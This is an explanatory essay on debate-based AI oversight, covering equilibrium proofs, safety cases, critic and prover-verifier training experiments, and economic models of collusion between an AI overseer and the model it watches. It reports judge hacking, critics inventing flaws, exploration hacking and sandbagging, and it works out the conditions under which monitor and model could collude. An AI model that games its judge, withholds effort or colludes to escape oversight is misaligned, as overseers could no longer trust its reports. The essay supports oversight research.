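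Rock-paper-scissors shows how large the difference can be between beating a known opponent and beating any opponent. Every move has a reply that beats it, but no move beats all the others. A player who knows the opponent's next move can always win, but that knowledge is useless if the opponent switches to another move.

Opponents change during training, so Bob may learn to answer the lies Alice currently tells, then have to start again when she learns different ones. A similar cycle could occur between the solver and auditor that Agarwal and colleagues trained together. When Bob has a dominant strategy, the best strategy for him to learn stays the same even as Alice changes. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training much more stable and tractable, though they report no training experiments.

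Their guarantee also applies to each question separately. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, so a trained Alice may still get a small fraction of them wrong, and these could be the ones that matter most.

But a dominant strategy may be only slightly better than the alternatives. With *ρ* = 4 and three layers, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a careful liar might win 63 out of 64. If training rewards her for individual debates, honesty raises her win rate by less than two percentage points, which other influences on training could easily outweigh. The advantage for honesty in prover-estimator debate also shrinks in proportion to 1/*ρᵈ*. Both guarantees assume that the debaters try to win, so they do not cover two models that do better by cooperating.

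### Will training reach the equilibrium?

A proof that honesty wins at equilibrium is useful only if training gets the models close to it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examined what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It makes four main claims:

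- Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
- Debaters that play this way give wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low once the agent is in use.
- The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim is difficult to establish because training might stop at a strategy that is better than similar strategies but not the best overall. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might know how to refute one kind of false argument but never do it. Alice would keep winning with that argument, and the training curves would look as though both models had finished learning.

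Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can partly check whether prover-estimator debate has succeeded from the average reward of Alice, the prover. If she can't produce stable arguments she knows to be true, her reward should fall below a known threshold. But the test requires Bob, the estimator, to be competent and not hold back, since otherwise a dishonest Alice would earn a high reward too.

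Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for this by freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward then dropped sharply, the original training must have missed something. If it barely changed, that would be some evidence that the models had not been holding back, although Bob could still be deliberately avoiding a strategy. Other ideas include using a trusted model to estimate how much further exploration could increase reward, and examining the models' internals. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, and call this "a major gap" in their argument.

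For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent by debate while it works, so that it faces the same pressure to be truthful as before. The agent would run for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company would reset the data centre after each run. The research paper the agent produced would have to pass several separate debates before anyone used it. This approach can work only where a few bad actions can't do serious damage. An error rate of 1% would allow ten bad answers in every thousand, and they assume that a misaligned agent would choose the ten most harmful ones.

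The second claim also has problems. The theorems treat the judge's answers as correct. Random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters would learn to exploit a bias that most people share. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing. Alice might use one word in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each looks true on its own but the argument is invalid. Cross-examination, in which Bob questions a separate copy of Alice that can't see how the debate has developed, can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

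### Honest arguments with another purpose

Even if training succeeds and every verdict is correct, the debaters still choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove it in several ways. She wins without saying anything false, but she picks evidence that also suggests the owners neglected the bridge's maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

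Holland and colleagues mathematically analyse a simplified case of the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates probabilities. Alice knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. She raises each estimate by a tiny amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowers it by Δ if the answer is no. Bob has to tolerate small discrepancies because honest estimates also vary, so her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ stays below a certain limit. The information she reveals grows roughly in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the hidden answer is clear.

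With the protocol's published constants and *K* = 1, that limit is about 0.0004, so revealing the answer would take millions of steps. A more practical protocol would have to tolerate larger discrepancies. If it allowed shifts of 0.01, about 10,000 steps might be enough. The theorem measures only how much information the debate record contains. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the pattern or be swayed by it, so the bridge example goes beyond what the theorem proves.

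Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error in Alice's recent estimates. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so a steady push in one direction shows up in the average. Averaging over 100 steps lets Bob detect a bias about a tenth as large as he could from a single step. In their analysis, an honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice whose bias is large enough for the new check to detect wins with probability at most 1/150. The check gives the judge more to examine, and it catches only a persistent bias. Alice could escape it by alternating between high and low estimates in a pattern that another reader knew how to decode.

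Many tasks have more than one correct solution, so a misaligned model can choose among them for its own purposes. *Unexploitable search* addresses this wider problem by proposing a zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the model doesn't exploit this freedom. As with debate, the guarantee applies only if training reaches that equilibrium.

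## Does training models to debate and criticise work in practice?

The debate theorems apply to players that already use their best strategies. In practice, a developer starts with a model that can write a plausible criticism of almost anything, and the reward determines whether training makes its criticisms more accurate or only more persuasive.

### What a critic is rewarded for

Suppose a critic reviews 100 programs, 30 of which contain a bug. A human reviewer working alone would find 10 of the bugs and pass the other 90 programs. If the developer rewards the critic whenever its critique persuades the reviewer to reject a program, the critic gains by inventing faults in the 70 programs that have none. If the developer instead rewards it for agreeing with the verdict the reviewer reached alone, a critic that never reports anything gets more reward than one that reports all 30 bugs and nothing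 else, because the first agrees with the reviewer on 90 programs and the second on 80.

Rewarding the critic for matching the gold label avoids both problems, but it leaves the critic's reasons unchecked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained to match experts' scores for mathematical proofs. When a proof was flawed, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the correct low score, even if the errors it described did not exist. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score.

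In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic more when another model, whose weights were frozen, successfully corrected its own code after reading the critique. An invented bug seldom helps the other model do this. However, the developer needs some way to tell whether the correction worked, such as tests.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could easily see whether a critique had found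 it, much as Rahman's principal knows which faults she planted. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more deliberately inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it reported more imaginary and trivial problems. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

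CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and 24% of the time they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's skill at picking out suspect answers may explain much of this difference, but reading a critique could also make people harsher. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the assisted ratings, so the study does not show whether better bug-finding leads to better models.

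### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games train the judge too, unlike CriticGPT, whose human raters did not change during training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and a stronger prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not that is the correct answer. In one toy task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that spot, so no coordinates could help the prover if the image had no plus sign.

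The outcome depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to anything its messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the particular question, the equilibria are exactly the methods of checking that are complete and sound. If both commit at the same time, those methods are still equilibria, but so is the outcome where the verifier ignores the prover.

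Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. They told a single prover to be "helpful" or "sneaky". Its reward favoured convincing solutions that were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers retrained a much smaller verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, using the true answers, and then trained the prover against it. The sneaky prover generally took longer to fool later verifiers.

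Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. Training it through the game instead left its solutions as easy to judge as they were at the start and improved its accuracy, but by less than training for correctness alone. The researchers call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into an easily checked form.

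The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

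These experiments relied on correct answers to train the verifier, but debate is supposed to work without them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that debate training helped a judge answer reading-comprehension questions. However, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

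### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this on contest mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote a solution, and the same model with a different prompt wrote a critique. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and voted on whether the final answer was right. Each role made up about half of each training batch. In either role, the model could reason at length in private before writing text for the judge. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

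The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 0.726 | 3 |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 0.747 | 4 |
| True answers | 0.773 | 1 |

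Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers (0.021 of 0.047). That percentage is uncertain because the result for training on true answers comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one percentage point higher or lower, debate would have closed 37% or 57% of the gap, respectively.

The results after the peak matter more to a developer. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, and a developer without the true answers would not have known when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Unlike the percentage of correct verdicts, it drops if the judge starts to accept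 or reject everything.

The solver trained without a critic learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not use these tricks late in training, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

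Debate might have looked more stable partly because it trained the solver more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. But slower training alone would not explain the higher peak. The researchers also matched solvers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run, without the cycling that can occur between a solver and an auditor.

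### Critics that win too easily

The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to treat misleading the judge as a failure, but its reward went up whenever the judge voted against the solver. Over training, its behaviour came to follow the reward rather than the prompt. Early on, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, and also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The critic behaved the same way under a second prompt that explicitly asked for the strongest case against the solver.

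In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. They can tolerate a critic that lies as long as the solver improves, because they intend to discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer.

A critic that lies too well stops the solver from improving. In early trials without a length limit, the critic won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. If right and wrong answers both lose, the solver can't learn from the reward which to prefer. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. Accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits, although the critic was more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated.

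The 150-word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge. It also doesn't fix the underlying problem, since the critic still used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject "catastrophic" flaws. Kenton and colleagues think critics will hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

Another test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The slow improvement may have been because the judge's votes were noisy or because it seldom changed its mind.

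### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it had achieved with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, replies showed no benefit in preliminary tests.

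The debates themselves were less encouraging. Critics facing the weak judge often bluffed, for instance by making up quotations from the solution, and solvers responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations. But the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it saw a reply, so the exchange may have helped even though neither side argued well.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, and some early attempts revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic, because correct answers earned more reward. With the weak judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. That critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable, but the solver still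 reached roughly its usual peak accuracy.

These results show that a reward can override an instruction in a prompt. They are less informative about a model that learned a harmful goal earlier in training and might hide it while the reward favours good behaviour. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misalignment to future work.

### Why another team saw more judge hacking

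Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver also became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed that the solution seemed correct and then attacked it in the final turn, after the solver's last chance to reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

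| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough that the solver had much to learn | Largely within the solver's ability from the start |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell sharply after about 50 steps |
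| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems and the models. They think the other team's solver could already answer most of the problems, so the team had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. That would leave the solver less to learn, but it does not obviously explain why the critic began producing insults with no substance.

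The limits on critiques probably matter more. Kenton and colleagues' critic also learned to hack the judge when they let it write at length, so unrestricted critics behaved the same way in both experiments. The critic had the last word in the main version of both experiments, so that alone cannot explain the difference. The judge's strength also mattered, since hacking was slower and milder when Wells and colleagues used a judge as capable as the debaters.

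A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right answers but 5% of wrong ones. A right answer still earns four times as much reward on average, so training still favours it. The solver stops learning only when that difference disappears, which may have happened when accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits. Wells and colleagues illustrated their results with a single random seed, so longer or repeated runs might have ended in the same collapse.

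### Does the critic need training?

Two other studies tested critiques without training any models. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training by selecting from many samples. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then had a weaker judge score every pair. Choosing the solution with the best score out of several imitates a solver that has learned to win, and choosing the most damaging critique imitates a trained critic.

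On programming problems, selecting solutions more strictly by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, but adding a critique prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one added almost no benefit, which suggests that developers could prompt a critic without training it. Letting the solver reply helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

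One of the published examples shows how a critique can persuade a judge for the wrong reason. A program used an incorrect formula to predict how many random moves, on average, it takes to visit every point of a network. The simplest case that exposes the error is a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row. The formula gives 6, but the true answer is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach an end, one to return to the middle, and an average of three more to reach the other end. One critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another was right that the program was wrong but gave the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

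In preliminary training runs at DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. Selecting among 50 solutions treats each question separately and can only find tricks that the model already uses. Reinforcement learning can build up a trick that works on every question, including one that a frozen critic misses.

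Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critique improves the judge's verdict. Their critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so it had no reason to attack good work. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Critiques improved the verdicts in three of the five, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The rate of wrong acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

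In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges also did less of their own checking. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because it tended to summarise what the critic said. A developer can test for both problems in advance by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's and seeing whether the judge still does its own checking when given a critique.

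Replies made almost no difference in this study, even where critiques helped. This fits DeepMind's finding that a reply helped only when the judge was weak. But none of these models had trained on the judge's verdicts, so the study measures how useful critiques are before critics learn what sways the judge.

### From mathematics to tasks without answers

Researchers test these methods on mathematics and programming because they need true answers to detect judge hacking. Arcadia Alignment argues that a method that fails on such tasks will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. Success carries over less easily to vaguer tasks because their judges may have less to check. In mathematics, a judge can redo a disputed calculation, and DeepMind's normal judge could solve two-thirds of the problems unaided. If a critic says that a business plan underestimates its competitors, the judge may have nothing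 comparable to check and could be swayed more by a confident tone.

Mathematics may be harder in one respect. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. Even after confirming that the critic had found a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. When a developer wants a sound argument rather than a correct number, finding a real flaw may be enough to reject the argument.

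Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found another reason for caution. The gains from training a model to please a judge carried over to new problems better than the gains from training it on true answers. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge tends to work on any question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If that is right, a model could learn to fool its judge on a few poorly judged tasks and then fool it on many others.

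Judges may also differ in whether they learn from a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) states its main result in its title. It is therefore risky to assume that a protocol tested with weak AI judges would perform the same with people.

For tasks without known correct answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models and checking the results with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. Zhou's experiments suggest a problem with this, since when models learned to write answers that fooled one judge, those answers often fooled larger judges too. Forecasting questions would avoid the problem, because researchers could train on the judge's verdicts now and later compare those verdicts with what happened.

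## When would an overseer and the model it oversees gain from collusion?

Debate works only if both models are trying to win. If they would both do better by going easy on each other, giving them opposite roles doesn't help the principal. The same is true of a monitor and the agent it watches. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s in factories, government agencies and regulated industries. They call the three parties the principal, the supervisor (here, the overseer) and the agent (the overseen model).

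### The price of silence

Suppose a factory owner can't tell which of a worker's pieces are faulty, so she hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number. Tirole (1985) used this example in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* to show why secret payments matter. If the owner can see every payment, she can pay the engineer a fixed salary, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two do best by hiding the faults and sharing the money the worker would have lost. The reports are then worthless, and the owner would be better off without an engineer.

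*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains the fuller model that Tirole published in 1986. The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, and in good conditions can slack off and blame bad ones. The owner has to pay the worker extra to prevent this. A supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, which the supervisor can hide but can't forge. The owner doesn't have to pay extra when shown this proof, so the worker has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

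A simple condition determines whether such a deal can work. Let *S* be the overseen model's stake, meaning what it loses if the overseer reports honestly. Let *k* be the share of any transfer's value that reaches the overseer, and *R* the reward the overseer gives up by staying silent. The model will give up at most *S*, so the overseer can receive at most *kS*. It does better to report if:

R > kS

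If the model stands to lose 10 and transfers lose half their value, the overseer's reward must exceed 5 to prevent collusion. If the reward were 4, the model could hand over 9, the overseer would receive 4.5, and both would gain. If it were 6, the model would have to hand over at least 12, which is more than it stands to lose. The table shows how the required reward changes with the circumstances.

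| Situation | Reward each overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Stake of 10, half of each transfer lost | above 5 |
| A harsher penalty doubles the stake to 20 | above 10 |
| 80% of each transfer lost | above 2 |
| A second auditor exposes one silence in ten, which costs the overseer 20 | above 2.5 |
| Four overseers have the same evidence, and any of them could report it | above 1.25 |

In the fourth row, the model keeps its stake only nine times in ten, so it will hand over at most 9, of which the overseer receives 4.5. The overseer also expects to lose 2 through exposure, leaving it a gain of 2.5. Mookherjee cites a 1993 extension of the collusion model, by Kofman and Lawarrée, in which external auditors cross-check internal ones who may be colluding with workers.

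In the inspection game, harsh penalties have the drawback of leading an auditor to check less often. The second row shows another drawback, since they also make the auditor's silence worth more to the model it audits.

A principal can respond by rewarding disclosure or by lowering the stake, and in the 1986 model the best contract does both. Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, reached a similar conclusion about regulators whom an industry might capture. Organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing interest groups' stake in regulation, which weakens regulated firms' incentives. A developer who lowered a model's stake in passing review would likewise give it less reason to do good work.

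Rewarding disclosure has a drawback: finding proof depends partly on luck, which makes the supervisor's pay risky, and people dislike risky pay. In this model, the principal loses nothing if the supervisor doesn't mind risk. Reinforcement learning roughly maximises average reward, so this drawback may matter less for AI. The assumption that overseers can't forge evidence matters more. An AI overseer often gives only its judgement rather than proof, so a large reward for reporting faults also encourages false alarms unless the principal can check the reports, for example by planting violations.

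The overseer and the model can also collude before the overseer has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a supervisor misreporting what it found and a supervisor accepting a payment to stop monitoring. An overseer that stops monitoring never has to make a report it knows to be false, so searching its reasoning for concealed findings would find none.

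### What replaces money?

Tirole expected most hidden transfers, even between people, to take forms other than money. For an overseer in training, a transfer counts only if it raises the overseer's own score. A frozen judge receives no score, so no transfer can reward it in this way. In deployment, a transfer would have to be something the overseer already prefers, if it has settled preferences.

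An overseer that shares the model's goals may stay silent without a transfer from the model. Suppose both favour the same outcome, so that each unit the model gains is worth *w* units to the overseer. If the model's stake in the overseer's silence is *S*, that silence is worth *wS* to the overseer. With *w* = 0.7 and *S* = 10, the reward for reporting must exceed 7 for the overseer to prefer reporting. If the overseer places no value on the reward, no reward is large enough.

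Reciprocity could also make collusion worthwhile. Suppose two models review each other's work in every round. Each gets *b* if the other is lenient, plus *c* if it reports honestly itself. Each therefore gets *b* if both are lenient and *c* if both report. If only one reports, it gets *b* + *c* and the other gets nothing. In a single round, reporting always yields *c* more than leniency.

Repetition can change this. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the weight each model gives to the next round relative to the present one. A 90% chance that the pair will meet again makes *δ* = 0.9, if the model values later rewards as much as present ones. Suppose each model stays lenient only as long as the other does. Continued leniency is worth *b* + *δb* + *δ*²*b* and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *δ*). A model that reports now gets *b* + *c* in this round and *c* in every later one. Leniency can therefore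 last if:

b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + c/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and simplifying gives:

δ ≥ c/b

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, leniency can last only if the discount factor is at least two-thirds. If honest reporting were worth more than mutual leniency, *c*/*b* would exceed 1 and no amount of repetition could sustain leniency. The condition shows only that leniency can last, since both models reporting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

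Simple learning programs have reached cooperative equilibria without exchanging messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations in which pricing programs that competed repeatedly learned to keep prices above the competitive level. But those programs were all sellers with the same aim. When one model always reviews and the other never does, the reviewed model cannot offer leniency in return. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI agents that check each other drift into mutual approval.

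### Separate episodes and memory

Developers usually divide training into separate episodes, and the algorithm credits each episode's reward only to what the model did in that episode. A lenient review lowers the overseer's reward by *c* in the current episode, while any favour in return would come in another episode. *δ* is therefore zero in the training signal, so training favours reporting.

Longer episodes can change this. If a developer scores a pair of models on a month-long project in which they review each other many times, a favour and its repayment both count toward the same score, so training can reinforce trading favours.

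Memory that persists between episodes also makes repayment possible, because each model can look up how the other treated it. But training will reinforce a favour only if the repayment counts toward the score for the episode in which the model granted the favour. A developer could unintentionally create this effect by comparing whole models on their average score over many linked episodes, because a group of models that return favours would score higher.

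In deployment, no training signal discourages an overseer from being lenient. An agent with persistent notes could recognise an overseer that had let something pass, and the overseer could recognise the agent. Whether they would act on this depends on whether their goals extend beyond the current task, which may not be clear from their training scores.

### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. This could let them coordinate without exchanging messages or interacting again.

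Suppose two copies review each other once, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 as before. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will report, because reporting adds 2 to its payoff whatever the other does. But a copy might treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If *p* is the probability that they choose alike, the average payoff is 3*p* for leniency and 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) for reporting. Leniency is better when *p* exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

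Shared weights don't guarantee that an overseer and the model it checks will agree enough to collude. The two have different instructions and see different text, and training can make them diverge further. DeepMind's critic shared its weights with the solver, yet became hostile rather than lenient. If only one copy reviews the other, it still needs a reason to give up its reward, such as a goal they share. Copies may also pass each other's mistakes simply because they have the same blind spots.

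The essay *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* extends the argument to systems that aren't copies. It claims that highly capable systems would independently reach the same best methods of reasoning, so each could predict the others from its own conclusions. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, doubts that a related route to cooperation, in which systems predict each other by reading code, will matter early on. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that early systems will be too messy for this and would have to study each other's behaviour, using the same kinds of tools that people use.

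### Can a principal divide the overseers?

In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a principal can prevent collusion even among AI systems that are individually untrustworthy and far more capable than people. The argument first appeared in a 2019 report, and he restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He writes that collusion is easiest when a few similar systems communicate freely, see what the others do, meet repeatedly and know all this about each other. It is hardest when many different systems have opposed objectives and limited communication, each system makes only one decision, and one defector can expose the rest.

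The bribe condition implies that adding overseers makes collusion harder, but much less so if the principal lets a majority overrule an objection. Suppose ten overseers would each receive 0.7 for reporting a fault, the model has 10 at stake, and transfers lose half their value. If a single report can block approval, the model has to bribe all ten overseers, which costs 14, more than its stake. If six votes are enough for approval, it has to bribe only six, which costs 8.4.

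Drexler also argues that good design naturally produces these conditions. Competing proposals and varied critics improve answers even when collusion is not a concern, and a fixed model that handles each problem separately has no history to act on. In his comments on the 2022 argument, he wrote that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment".

Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expect very capable systems to find a way to cooperate whenever all of them would gain from it. Opposed aims may not prevent this. Suppose two systems each want sole control of a resource, which each values at 1, and the principal will shut both down if either reports the other. If they agree to stay silent and later toss a coin for the resource, the expected value to each is 0.5, while shutdown is worth 0. Both therefore prefer the agreement, provided each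 can trust the other to honour it.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", rather than general remarks about how clever the systems are. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. But a developer has to know whether a particular arrangement works, and nobody has a theorem for that either. Some people who find his argument convincing still think it requires large, carefully designed groups of systems, and expect two very capable systems in an unrestricted debate to collude.

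Christiano objects that Yudkowsky's argument relies too heavily on what the AI systems would want. Developers can keep training and selecting until they find a model that raises compelling objections to other models' proposals, whether or not it wants to. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if the systems are inclined to cooperate and the abilities that developers can test and select for also fail as checks. DeepMind's hostile critic supports Christiano's view, at least for current models on mathematics problems. But selection works only on behaviour that appears during training, so it gives less assurance about a model that raises strong objections in training and withholds them later.

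Current practice also falls well short of Drexler's conditions. Monitors often share a base model with the agents they watch, most large language models are trained on overlapping text, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated.

### Safeguards borrowed from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues list methods that governments and firms use against collusion among people, and suggest equivalents for AI. Each method changes one or more of the quantities above.

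| Safeguard | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting | Raises *R* and *c* | Encourages false alarms |
| Opposed rewards | Makes *R* equal to *S* | Doesn't cover what both systems value outside the game |
| Smaller gains from passing review | Lowers *S* and *b* | Weakens the incentive to do good work |
| Rotation of overseers | Lowers *δ* | Fails if the overseers are copies or share records |
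| Different base models | Lowers *w* and *p* | Similar training data may still make them alike |
| Restricted communication | Lowers *k* and makes deals harder to arrange | Hinders useful cooperation |
| Random rechecks | Adds a risk to staying silent | Needs someone who can tell whether the overseer was right |
| Separate control of oversight | Stops those who gain from approvals from lowering *R* | Doesn't make the models themselves any less alike |

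The most direct way to counter bribery is to give the overseer and the model opposed rewards. In DeepMind's debates, the critic lost whatever the solver gained from the critic's silence. Under such rewards, no bribe can leave both better off if any of its value is lost in the transfer.

Rotating partners makes reciprocity harder to sustain. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, a model that stops being lenient gains 2 now and loses 1 at each later meeting with the same partner, so leniency can last only if the model expects at least two more meetings. A pair with a 90% chance of continuing after each round can expect nine more. If each model draws one of ten partners at random every round, it can expect only 0.9 more meetings with its current partner. Tirole gives the same explanation for why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts, even though long relationships have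 other benefits. Rotation achieves little if the ten partners are copies with a shared memory, because any of them can then return a favour done for another.

To break up cartels, competition authorities often grant immunity to the first member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents a similar deal, but warn that agents might learn to make false accusations, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. The threat of punishment is also weaker if a developer can easily reset or copy a model that has misbehaved.

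Some safeguards interfere with each other. For example, restricting communication can leave an overseer unable to report collusion it knows about. The principal could avoid this by giving each overseer a private reporting channel that the other models can't read or block.

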